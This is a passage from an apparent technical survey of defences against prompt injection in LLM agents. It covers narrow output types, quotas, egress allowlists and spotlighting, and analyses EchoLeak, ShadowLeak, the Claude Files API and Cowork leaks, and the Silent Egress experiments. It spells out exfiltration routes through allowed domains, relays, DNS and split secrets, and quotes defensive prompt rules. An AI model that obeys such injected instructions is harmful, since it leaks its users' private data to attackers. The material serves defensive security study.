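- **Bug fixing.** The agent repairs a program on the basis of a public bug report, which also tells it to create an unrelated file. The reading model passes on a category for the bug and the positions of suspicious code, given as file and line numbers. Another model, which has not seen the report, writes three possible plans, and a judge that *has* seen it returns only the number of the best one.

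The judge's answer chooses one of three plans, so it can carry at most about 1.6 bits. An attacker who took complete control of the judge could make it choose the worst plan but could not add a new one.

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack, ordinary → protected | Successful attacks, ordinary → protected |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
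| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

For shopping and scheduling, the protection caused no measurable loss in performance. A review reduces quite well to a score, and an email about a meeting to a few time slots. But bug reports contain explanations that line numbers cannot convey, and on that task the protected agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable trial and error to find a suitable set of fields for it.

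Each study used one fixed injection text, so the zeros alone are weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. The design is a better argument, because the persuasiveness of the attacker's text makes no difference if the privileged model never sees any of it.

That holds only if there is no other route, and the scheduling agent appears to have one. Its reading model also stores a free-text description of the meeting. The privileged model cannot read this description directly, but it has the text inserted into the user's calendar, which it reads when arranging meetings. Unless the description stays hidden once it is in the calendar, text written by the other person could reach the privileged model the next time it schedules something. Each test covered a single meeting, so the experiment could not have revealed this.

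An attacker can also get false values through in the permitted types. For example, a hostile reviewer might persuade the reading model to score a good product at zero. Jacob and colleagues regard such deception as separate from prompt injection, and their design does not try to prevent it, but it may still achieve the reviewer's aim of stopping the sale. Taking the median score protects against one false score, but not against someone who writes most of the reviews.

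The accounts assistant could use narrow types for the VAT query. A model without tools would read the invoice and return the total, the VAT and the matching order, chosen from a list of the company's open orders. Ordinary code would compare the amounts with the order and, if they differed, send a standard message to the billing address on file. The supplier could still state a false amount, as he could on paper, but the model's output would have no field that could carry a request for the supplier list.

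The clerk also asked for a summary of the day's invoices, which cannot be reduced to numbers and fixed choices. It needs sentences, and some of them may repeat what the supplier wrote. The model without tools can still write the summary, as long as the application shows it only to the clerk and never passes it to a model that can send email.

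## Rate limits and quotas

A rate limit blocks tool calls beyond a set number in a given period, whereas schema validation checks each call on its own. The program that enforces the limit keeps a separate count for each API key (the credential an application sends with its requests), signed-in user or network address.

The simplest rate limit resets its counts at fixed times, such as the start of every hour. A caller can then use one hour's allowance in the last minute of that hour and the next hour's allowance a minute later. To prevent this, many services count calls over the past sixty minutes, or give each caller an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum. A *quota* usually covers a longer period or a whole task, and it may count something other than calls, such as bytes sent or money spent.

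Engineers built these limits, which count requests, for attacks that need many of them. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities. Trying them all takes ten seconds at a thousand guesses a second, but almost three weeks at five guesses every 15 minutes. Copying a shop's whole catalogue takes thousands of page requests, and flooding a server takes more requests than it can handle. All three attacks require far more requests than an ordinary customer makes.

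### One invoice and three calls

Suppose the company accepts at most 20 messages an hour from any one sender, and lets the accounts assistant make up to 200 database queries and send up to 60 emails an hour. The supplier sends one invoice. The assistant reads it, looks up the supplier records and emails them out. If the assistant had already sent 12 emails that hour, this one brings the total to 13, well below the limit of 60.

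The query and the email both count toward the assistant's limits, because both use its credentials. Only one incoming message counts against the supplier, as it would for any other supplier who sent a bill that day. Lowering the limits wouldn't help, because the assistant needs enough calls to do the clerk's work and the attack needs only a few of them.

Rate limits do restrict how large an incident can become. If an injection made the assistant send a fraudulent notice to 5,000 customers one at a time, a limit of 60 messages an hour would let no more than 60 go out in the first hour, and someone might notice before the second. Limits also slow an injection that makes the assistant delete records one by one or run up a bill by repeating an expensive call.

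### What an attacker gains by trying again

Most injections fail, so an attacker may have to send several. Limits can help if they count the attacker's attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how the Anthropic model, released in November 2025, performed on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

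Narisetty and colleagues appear to have wrongly attributed these figures to coding environments. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (the report a developer publishes about a new model) describes tests at one, ten and a hundred attempts only for Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers tool use. The card's coding results come from a different test and are much lower.

If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

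*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.*

With *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, and much lower at a hundred attempts.

The likely reason is that some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the benchmark's cases and no chance in the other 37%. One attempt would then succeed 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 34% and a hundred attempts 63%, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit too, and a better attacker might succeed even in the cases assumed here to be impossible. But whenever the chances vary between cases, repetition helps less than the formula predicts, because many of the later attempts are made on the harder cases.

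Narisetty and colleagues write that the failure probability climbs "toward certainty under repetition". These three figures don't show that, since they are equally compatible with a curve that levels off at 63%. Narisetty and colleagues are right, however, in their more careful claim that such a defence reduces incidents without setting a bound on them.

The company's limit has to be tight to be of much use, because the attacker's chance of success rises fastest in the early attempts. The first ten attempts raised it to about a third, and the next ninety added 29 percentage points. A limit of a hundred attempts would have left him with most of what he could hope to gain.

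### Figures for newer models

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives more recent results than those for Opus 4.5. They are for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, on a newer benchmark of indirect injections. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within fifteen attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers, but it adds that the new model is in some cases more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

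The 4.7% and 0.2% figures come from benchmarks with different attacks and tasks, so the fall between them is not a single trend. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the newer benchmark was introduced because Claude models had come close to the best possible score on the older one.

Results also depend heavily on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that 200 injection attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. According to the same report, when the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, as did 78.6% of attackers who were allowed 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%.

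| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% within 200 | 75% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

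The gap appears in every row, even for the Opus 4.5 coding test, where the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that can use its 200 attempts to refine the attack. Refinement should make later attempts more likely to succeed, but it evidently did not make up for the cases where attacks kept failing.

Shade also improves between tests, which makes its figures hard to compare across releases. In coding, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model may have been weaker in this respect, or it may have faced a stronger attacker.

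The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios, but this result covers only the attacks Anthropic tried. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average attack success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection. That rate is the share of attack attempts that worked in those tests, so it doesn't tell a particular company how likely an attacker is to break into its agent.

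### Attempts spread over many senders

To limit an attacker's attempts, the company must be able to count them. A limit of one invoice per sender per day would hold a malicious supplier with one address to one attempt a day. If he writes from a hundred addresses, the company's records show a hundred senders with one message each. The company could limit the total messages the assistant reads, but legitimate invoices would count toward the same limit.

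An attacker may also need only one attempt per victim. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public page or in a shared document can reach any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target. If 10,000 agents each read the page once and the injection works 0.2% of the time, about 20 of them will obey it, even though none of the 10,000 has done anything more often than usual. The real rate could be far from 0.2%, but even a low rate can harm some of the agents' owners.

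If the assistant runs on a publicly available model, an attacker can also open his own account, build a similar assistant and refine his wording there. The company's limits don't apply to those attempts, so he may have tried many times before the company can count his first attempt. Attacks can even carry over between models. Gray Swan selected the attacks in its Agent Red Teaming benchmark because they had worked on several models besides the one that people first used them against.

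### Who spends the allowance

A company can also set a quota on the assistant's actions within one task, such as one sent email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses two small agents under such a quota. Both follow a plan that a trusted program fixes before the agent reads anything untrusted. A *runtime monitor*, ordinary code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call, permits one outgoing message per run. Dongol counts an injection as causing a leak only if it reveals something that the same agent would never reveal when ignoring injections. Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked the results.

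In the first example, Budget Race, Alice's agent reads her calendar and a private reset code, then opens an email from an attacker. The plan is to reply with the calendar if the email is a meeting request. The attacker sends a genuine meeting request that also asks for the reset code, and the model sends the attacker the code before the plan reaches its own reply. The monitor allows this message because it is the first of the run, then refuses Alice's intended reply because the first message used up the allowance.

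The quota worked as designed and let exactly one message out. As Dongol puts it, a budget limits "how many calls happen, not which ones". A larger quota would be worse, because with two messages both the code and the calendar would go out, and Alice would not have a missing reply to make her suspicious.

The second example, Budget First, reverses the order. The agent sends the calendar before it opens the attacker's email, then reads the email and shows it to Alice. By then the allowance is used up, so the monitor blocks every message requested in the injection. Dongol proves this for every possible wording of the request, regardless of how well the model resists. The proof assumes that the model can act only through the monitor, and that the timing of its obedience doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.

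The guarantee covers only the tool with the quota. In this example, the agent may still make requests to the inbox, and if the attacker can observe those, an injection could put a secret into one of them. The agent also can't answer the email it has just read.

The accounts assistant could do some of its work in this order, using up its message allowance on the morning's payment reminders before it opens the new invoices. But it couldn't query a VAT charge this way, because it has to read the invoice before it knows what to ask. The allowance must also not renew while the invoice is still in the context window, or the hidden request could cause the assistant to send another message.

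### Capping a slow leak

Where the assistant does have to send messages after reading an invoice, a quota can still limit how much leaves. A field with a fixed set of values carries a limited number of bits per call, so over any period

*the most that can leak = calls allowed × bits per call.*

If the quota is 20 calls a day and the attacker uses every call for the leak, the table shows how long it would take to leak either a random 96-bit password or a 10-megabyte supplier database.

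| Field | Most it can leak per day | Time for the password | Time for the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 20 bits | 5 days | About 11,000 years |
| A choice among 37 values | 104 bits | 1 day | About 2,100 years |
| 500 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet | 60,000 bits | The first call | About 3.7 years |

A quota protects large collections of data well, but it does little to protect short secrets. If the system can write free text in its emails, lowering the quota barely helps, because the first email can contain the whole secret.

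The formula leaves out how many of the 20 calls the assistant made and when it made them, both of which the attacker might observe. The number of calls adds less than one bit over the whole day, but their timing can add much more. If the attacker can tell in which minute of the day a message arrived, the timing of one message can carry about 10.5 bits, because a day has 1,440 minutes. A yes-or-no field would then leak more through its timing than through its content. The company can prevent this by holding the messages and releasing them together at a fixed time each day.

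The company also has to decide whose calls count towards the total. Ten assistants that share a database but have separate quotas can leak ten times as much as one, and a secret split over several tools or destinations can get past counters that track each one separately. The design by Eisenach and colleagues avoids part of this problem by keeping a total for each kind of private data.

A daily quota only slows the leak, since the attacker can continue the next day if the injected instruction is still in the assistant's memory or in a document it reads again. A quota that never resets would cap the total loss, but legitimate messages also count towards it, so the assistant would eventually have to stop until someone at the company raised the quota.

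## Network segmentation and outbound allowlists

A quota limits how many messages the accounts assistant can send, and network policy limits where they can go. The company uses *segmentation*, dividing its network into zones, such as one for databases and another for staff computers, and permitting only certain connections between them. A *firewall* between two zones checks each new connection against a set of rules and blocks any that the rules do not permit.

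Engineers call traffic that leaves a system *egress*. The company can restrict it with an *allowlist*, which names the permitted destinations and excludes everything else. An *egress proxy* usually enforces the list. The assistant's server has no direct route to the internet, so it must make every connection through the proxy.

### What firewalls and proxies can inspect

A simple firewall reads the network address at each end of a connection and the *port*, a number that indicates the type of service (such as 443 for encrypted web traffic). An address doesn't reliably identify a website, because many sites can share one address and a large site may use hundreds. An egress proxy therefore usually checks the domain name, which the assistant's server has to give when it asks for a connection. Encryption still hides from the proxy which page the assistant requests and what data it sends.

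To inspect those, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. The company installs the proxy's certificate on the assistant's server, so the server accepts the proxy in place of the real website. The proxy then decrypts each request, examines it and forwards it over a second encrypted connection. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar system at Anthropic, where an agent's code runs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment, and all outbound requests go through a proxy that decrypts them. The sandbox identifies itself to the proxy with a token that lists the permitted domains and expires after four hours.

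| Control | What it can inspect | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Network addresses and port | Domain name, page and data, if the connection is encrypted |
| Egress proxy without decryption | Domain name | Page and data |
| Egress proxy with decryption | The whole request, including any credential and data | Whose text prompted the request |

### Two approved connections

In the accounts example, the database of supplier records is in an inner zone, where it can neither accept connections from the internet nor make connections to it. The assistant's server may query the database and pass outgoing email to the company's mail server. When the assistant follows the instructions in the invoice, the supplier list travels from the database to the assistant, then to the mail server, then to the attacker's mailbox.

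The firewall rules permit each of those connections, and each has an ordinary use. But the rules apply to one connection at a time, and the list passes from the database connection to the mail connection inside the context window, where no network device can inspect it. An agent that is allowed to read data inside the network and send it outside therefore connects two zones that the company meant to keep apart.

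Even if the company removed every outside destination from the assistant's allowlist, this email would still get the supplier records out. To send it, the assistant's server connects only to the company's own mail server, which delivers to any address because staff need it to. The allowlist would help with the assistant's other tool, which fetches web pages. If the invoice told the assistant to open a page on the attacker's site and put the supplier names in the web address, the proxy would refuse the connection.

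Segmentation also backs up the permission checks. If the payroll database is in a zone closed to the assistant's server, an injection cannot reach it, even if an administrator has mistakenly given the assistant's account too many permissions.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Security's account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material.

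Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the data had to leave through its reply, which the employee's browser displayed as part of a web page. Browsers automatically fetch a page's images from the addresses the page gives, and those addresses can contain data. To guard against this, Microsoft had sent the browser a *content security policy*, a list of the domains from which the page may load images.

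| Step | Check | Why the step passed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Spam and malware filtering | It was plain text with nothing malicious attached |
| Copilot retrieves the email | A classifier that looks for injections | The text read like a message to an employee and never mentioned AI |
| Copilot takes private data from its context | The employee's access permissions | The employee was allowed to read that data |
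| The reply includes an outside address | A filter that removes outside links | The filter did not recognise one way of writing them |
| The browser fetches the image | The list of permitted image domains | The address belonged to Microsoft Teams |
| Teams fetches the attacker's address | None on the browser's side | The request came from Microsoft's own service |

The image policy blocked direct requests to the attacker's domain. But it allowed about thirty other domains, some with all their subdomains, and the researchers searched these for one that would pass a request on. They first found a way through SharePoint, where any Microsoft customer, including an attacker, can set up a site, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the site. Teams had a service that fetched content from any outside address it received, and using it required no action from the victim. The browser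 contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then sent the attacker's server a request whose address contained the stolen data.

As far as Ravia knows, a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. A company's own egress proxy would have recorded only a connection from an employee's browser to Teams, which a Microsoft 365 customer can hardly block.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. According to the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw and users don't need to do anything. The advisory also lists the flaw as not exploited, so EchoLeak is known only as a demonstration by researchers on a widely used product.

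Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The record in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws, shows that both rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but only Microsoft counted damage beyond the flawed component and a small risk of altered data.

Reddy and Gujral recommend several defences, including a stricter image policy, and rate how each would have fared against each step of the attack. The ratings are their own judgement. Their text refers to tests, but they say elsewhere that they ran no experiments. A strict policy would have had to exclude Microsoft's own Teams service, so whoever wrote the allowlist would have had to know that Teams would fetch outside addresses on request.

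### ShadowLeak

EchoLeak's last permitted step began with a request to Teams from the victim's browser, which crossed the victim's network, but the data stolen in ShadowLeak never crossed that network. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, published in September 2025, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads web pages and connected accounts before writing a report. The attacker emails someone who has connected Gmail to the agent. When that person asks for research on the day's messages, the agent reads the attacker's email, finds a name and address in another message, and opens a URL that contains both.

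Suppose an employee makes this request from the office. The email is on Google's servers, and the agent runs in OpenAI's cloud and contacts the attacker's site from there. The company's network carries the employee's question to ChatGPT and brings back the report. Its firewall and proxy correctly allow both, but the leaked data never passes through them.

Radware concludes that a company's web gateways, browser policies and device monitoring cannot detect such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says only that the request could be absent from the records of the user's browser and the company's devices. The company can still forbid staff to connect their mailboxes to ChatGPT, but once they do, only OpenAI can restrict where the agent sends what it reads.

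OpenAI's agent refused Radware's early attempts, and when the researchers got it to try opening the page, a restriction on suspicious addresses blocked some of the requests. The final email presented the request as part of an official procedure, which got past the model's training. It also had the agent encode the personal details, and the researchers believe this worked because the later check received only a harmless-looking string. They report that the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests but don't say how many they ran. They also found no list limiting which sites the agent could open.

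Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. OpenAI could restrict altered links because the requests started on its own network, but ZombieAgent later got around that restriction. A short list of permitted sites would have been harder to get around, but an agent that researches arbitrary questions has to open pages nobody could have listed in advance.

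### One domain, many customers

Anthropic used a short allowlist for code that Claude ran in a sandbox. In October 2025 the default setting was "Package managers only", named after the services programmers use to download software libraries. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* pointed out that the list also contained api.anthropic.com, the address other programs use to reach Anthropic's services. One of those services, the Files API, stores files that customers upload.

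In the demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains an injection. Claude copies the user's most recent conversation into a file and uploads it to Anthropic using the attacker's API key, which is included in the document, so the file goes into the attacker's account.

| Step | Question for the check | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reads the document | Has the user supplied it? | Yes |
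| Claude reads an earlier conversation | May Claude search this user's past chats? | Yes, the user has that feature |
| The sandbox opens a connection | Is the domain on the list? | Yes |
| Anthropic's server receives the file | Is the key genuine, and may its account store files? | Yes to both |

In the earlier examples, the agent used only its owner's authority. Here it used the owner's authority to read the data and the attacker's to store it. Because authentication worked at the final step, the file ended up where the attacker could open it.

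Narrow fields and quotas would slow a leak through an email or a link, but an upload can carry far more data. Embrace The Red reports a limit of 30 megabytes per upload. A single upload could therefore hold the entire 10-megabyte supplier database, which would take years to leak under a quota of 20 short messages a day.

The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused many variations, especially those in which the key was visible, before the researcher found another that succeeded. He reported the flaw on 25 October, and Anthropic's reporting programme closed the case within an hour as out of scope. Five days later Anthropic told him that this had been a mistake and that data leaks of this kind were in scope.

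The same route was open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the user chooses which folder it may open. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed a planted document making Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, upload a confidential loan estimate to an attacker's account without needing anyone's approval. In another test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells monitoring of AI products, but Anthropic later confirmed the flaw. Two days after PromptArmor's report, Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic had acknowledged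 the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

### Checking the account as well as the address

In May 2026 Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described the fix. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API and passes on only requests with the token issued to that machine for the session. If an injection supplies another key, the proxy rejects the request, even though the domain is still on the allowlist. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, because those headers could have opened a relay like the one in EchoLeak.

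The check has to be on the user's side. Anthropic's servers receive files from many customers, and an upload from Cowork with the attacker's key looks the same as one from the attacker. Only the virtual machine has the information needed to tell that the request came from someone else's session. Embrace The Red had suggested a very similar rule in October that would let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

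Anthropic now describes each entry on its allowlist as a "capability grant", because listing a domain makes every function of that domain available to an attacker. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. In Hardy's terms, an entry is closer to ambient authority than to a capability, because it applies to every request from the machine.

After the fix, an injection can still cause an upload, but the file goes to the user's own account, and the attacker would need some other way to read it. The rule covers only Anthropic's API. According to Embrace The Red, it was quite possible that other domains on the October list allowed similar attacks, and sites that distribute software generally let anyone with an account publish something. Each of these sites needs its own rule, written by someone who knows what the site can do.

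Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that the web version of Claude Code uses for git, the program with which developers exchange code. The sandbox holds only a limited credential. The proxy checks that credential and the content of each git request, for example whether the agent is sending code only to the branch (a separate line of work within a repository) set for the session. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. This stops an injection from sending code to a stranger's repository. If the session's own repository is public, however, the agent could still publish private data there in a request that passes every check.

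### Leaks behind a harmless reply

These cases show that a leak is possible, but not how often an agent would attempt one or how much a plain allowlist would help. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Silent Egress*. They ran their agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The application fetched the page and added its title, description, text and links to the context window, which also held a made-up secret.

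The researchers placed an injection in one of four parts of the page: the title, the description, the body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the injection told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all. A simulated attacker server recorded every request it received, so the count did not depend on the model's own reports.

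A request reached that server in 423 runs (88.1%). No request reached it in another 120 runs with harmless pages. Redirects made almost no difference. The position of the injection also made almost no difference when the agent had to send the secret in one piece.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user was harmless. The user asked for a summary and got one, so a filter that inspected only the reply would have missed the leak. Someone would have had to check the network traffic or the record of tool calls to detect it.

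Lan and colleagues describe their setup as deliberately favourable to the attacker. The secret was already in the context window, and the developer's standing instructions contained little beyond the format for tool calls. They call their success rates a lower bound because the injections were simple, but the favourable setup means that 88.1% is not a minimum for agents in ordinary use.

They also argue that larger models might be more vulnerable because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions better, but they tested only one model. Anthropic reports much lower rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark, about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. These figures come from the model's own developer and cover different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the 88.1%, but they don't support the idea that stronger models leak more.

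#### Splitting the secret

Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable. A request reached the attacker in 185 of the 240 split runs (77%), compared with 238 of 240 (99%) when the agent sent the secret whole. A split attack takes several tool calls, and the model has to keep track of which piece comes next.

Lan and colleagues also counted the runs in which the first request contained any part of the secret, which were 96.7% when the secret was sent whole and 26.3% when it was split. They say splitting made the attack stealthier, because a filter that looks for a complete secret in one request would miss a four-character piece. But by their definition a single piece counts as a leak, so a split attack that worked as planned should have scored close to 77%. The lower figure suggests that many of the requests contained no recognisable piece. Their figure for the first three requests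 is lower still, which is impossible under the same definition because the first three include the first.

The researchers define a measure of how often all four pieces of a secret arrived but report no result for it, and they didn't test split secrets against any content filter. A short piece of a password is hard to recognize, so splitting could plausibly evade a filter, but the experiment doesn't show how well it works. Splitting doesn't help an attacker get past a list of permitted domains, because every piece goes to the same unlisted address.

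#### Comparing defences

The comparison used the simplest combination: an injection in the body of the page, direct access and a whole secret. It included 30 runs without a defence and 30 with each of the following defences.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted a request | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strengthened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
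| Delimiters around the page | 100% | 100% |
| Strengthened prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of these together | 0% | 0% |

The researchers strengthened the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, by adding an order never to follow instructions from web content. The model still followed the injection in 20 of the 30 runs. Using delimiters to mark the page as untrusted data made no difference by itself. Adding them to the strengthened prompt prevented three more leaks, which could easily be chance in so few runs. Labels worked far better on larger models in tests by Zverev and colleagues and by Peh, so the model's size may partly explain the failure here.

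With the allowlist, the agent attempted the request in all thirty runs, and the proxy blocked it each time. The list had four domains, the attacker's was not among them, and no wording in the injection could add it. Because the outcome follows from this rule, the number of runs matters little here, though thirty would be weak evidence for a defence that relies on the model following instructions.

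However, the test was easy for the allowlist to pass. The researchers deliberately chose a domain clearly outside the list, and none of the attacks was *adaptive*, meaning designed to get past the specific defence. By contrast, the attackers in EchoLeak and the Files API case chose a listed domain to get past the allowlist. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and mention hijacked legitimate sites and trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere.

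The results for the three filters are harder to use. The suspicious-address filter blocked any address containing the word "collect", which was part of the address format in the researchers' own attacks, but an attacker could pick another word. The other two filters inspect a request only after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often it tries. Yet attempts fell to 23.3% with one and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the monitoring was active, but they don't explain how it could have detected a filter that had not yet blocked anything.

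### What a list of destinations guarantees

If all of an agent's traffic has to pass through the proxy, the agent cannot connect to an unlisted destination, no matter who wrote the instruction or how persuasive it is. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt told Claude to read the colleague's cloud-service credentials and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's network and file access could have stopped it.

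"All traffic" has to include lookups in the domain name system (DNS). Before a computer connects to a site, it asks DNS for the site's network address, and the query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. If the assistant's server may look up any name, an attacker can receive data as part of the name, even though the proxy would refuse the connection itself. Lan and colleagues did not test this route. The company can close it by having the proxy do the lookups, and only for names on the allowlist.

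Even then, the list determines only where the agent connects, and the data may go further:

*who can receive the data = everyone who can read it at a listed destination + everyone to whom a listed destination will forward it.*

An outbound allowlist can still let data leak if the attacker can use an allowed service too, or if that service forwards data elsewhere. Files uploaded to Anthropic's API were exposed because the attacker was also a customer. EchoLeak worked because Teams forwarded the request. An accounts assistant's mail server will likewise forward data to anyone with an email address. Removing a domain from the allowlist reduces both risks. If the agent needs the domain, the company has to control individual operations, as Anthropic did with its session token.

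Strict isolation can also interfere with a company's other defences. Anthropic found that the security software companies install on staff computers to watch for suspicious activity could detect that Cowork's virtual machine was running but could not inspect what happened inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as monitoring the agent live.

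An outbound allowlist also doesn't protect anything the agent can change without leaving the network. Cowork can damage any file in the folder the user has opened to it, so Anthropic lets the user make the folder read-only or forbid deletions there. If the accounts assistant could update supplier records, instructions in an invoice might cause it to replace another supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The assistant would connect only to the company's own database, and the next payment run would send the money to the attacker over the company's usual connection to its bank.

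## Training and filters that try to recognise injections

A network rule takes effect only after the model has followed the instructions in the invoice and tried to open a connection. Developers also try to stop the model from following them, by marking untrusted text before the model reads it, training the model to give such text less weight, or screening it with a second model. All of these defences rely on a model judging text correctly, which nobody can guarantee for every possible wording. The evidence for them therefore comes from tests, and different tests of the same defence have given very different results.

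### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting* alters untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft describe three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model never to follow instructions in the altered text.

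| Method | What the application does to the document | Successful attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50–60% |
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after it | About half as many |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a symbol | 3.1% |
| Encoding | Rewrites it in a code such as base64 | 0% |

The last two figures are for summarising documents. For answering questions about them, the figures were 8.0% and 1.8%. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language tests. With encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo performed much worse because it made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 handled most tasks well.

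Spotlighting leaves the model unchanged and relies on it to connect the marking with the warning, and to follow the warning rather than the document. Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 documents, all containing variations on one simple attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a keyword. None of the attacks was adaptive. The researchers note that an attacker who knew the delimiters could insert his own, and they advise developers to use one of the other two methods.

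They credit the improvement to a continuous signal of where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests another cause. Google's researchers inserted a marker every eight characters into the parts of an email that an attacker could control, and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the injection's key phrases, so the model became less likely to recognise them as instructions. If so, spotlighting protects against familiar phrases more than against untrusted text in general. The researchers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

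### Training a model to rank its sources

Training can teach a model which instructions to prefer, whereas marking relies on a warning in each prompt. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares existing models to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. It proposes ranking instructions by source, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user's request, then anything a tool returns. When two instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the higher-ranked source.

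Developers train a model to rank its sources of instructions by generating conversations in which the sources conflict and rewarding the model for following the higher-ranked one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says that published methods still stop at three or four levels and don't penalise serious violations more than minor ones. Ordinary training data also reinforces the ranking. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), most recorded conversations show a model obeying its system prompt, so a model learns to trust that position even from data that wasn't designed to teach it.

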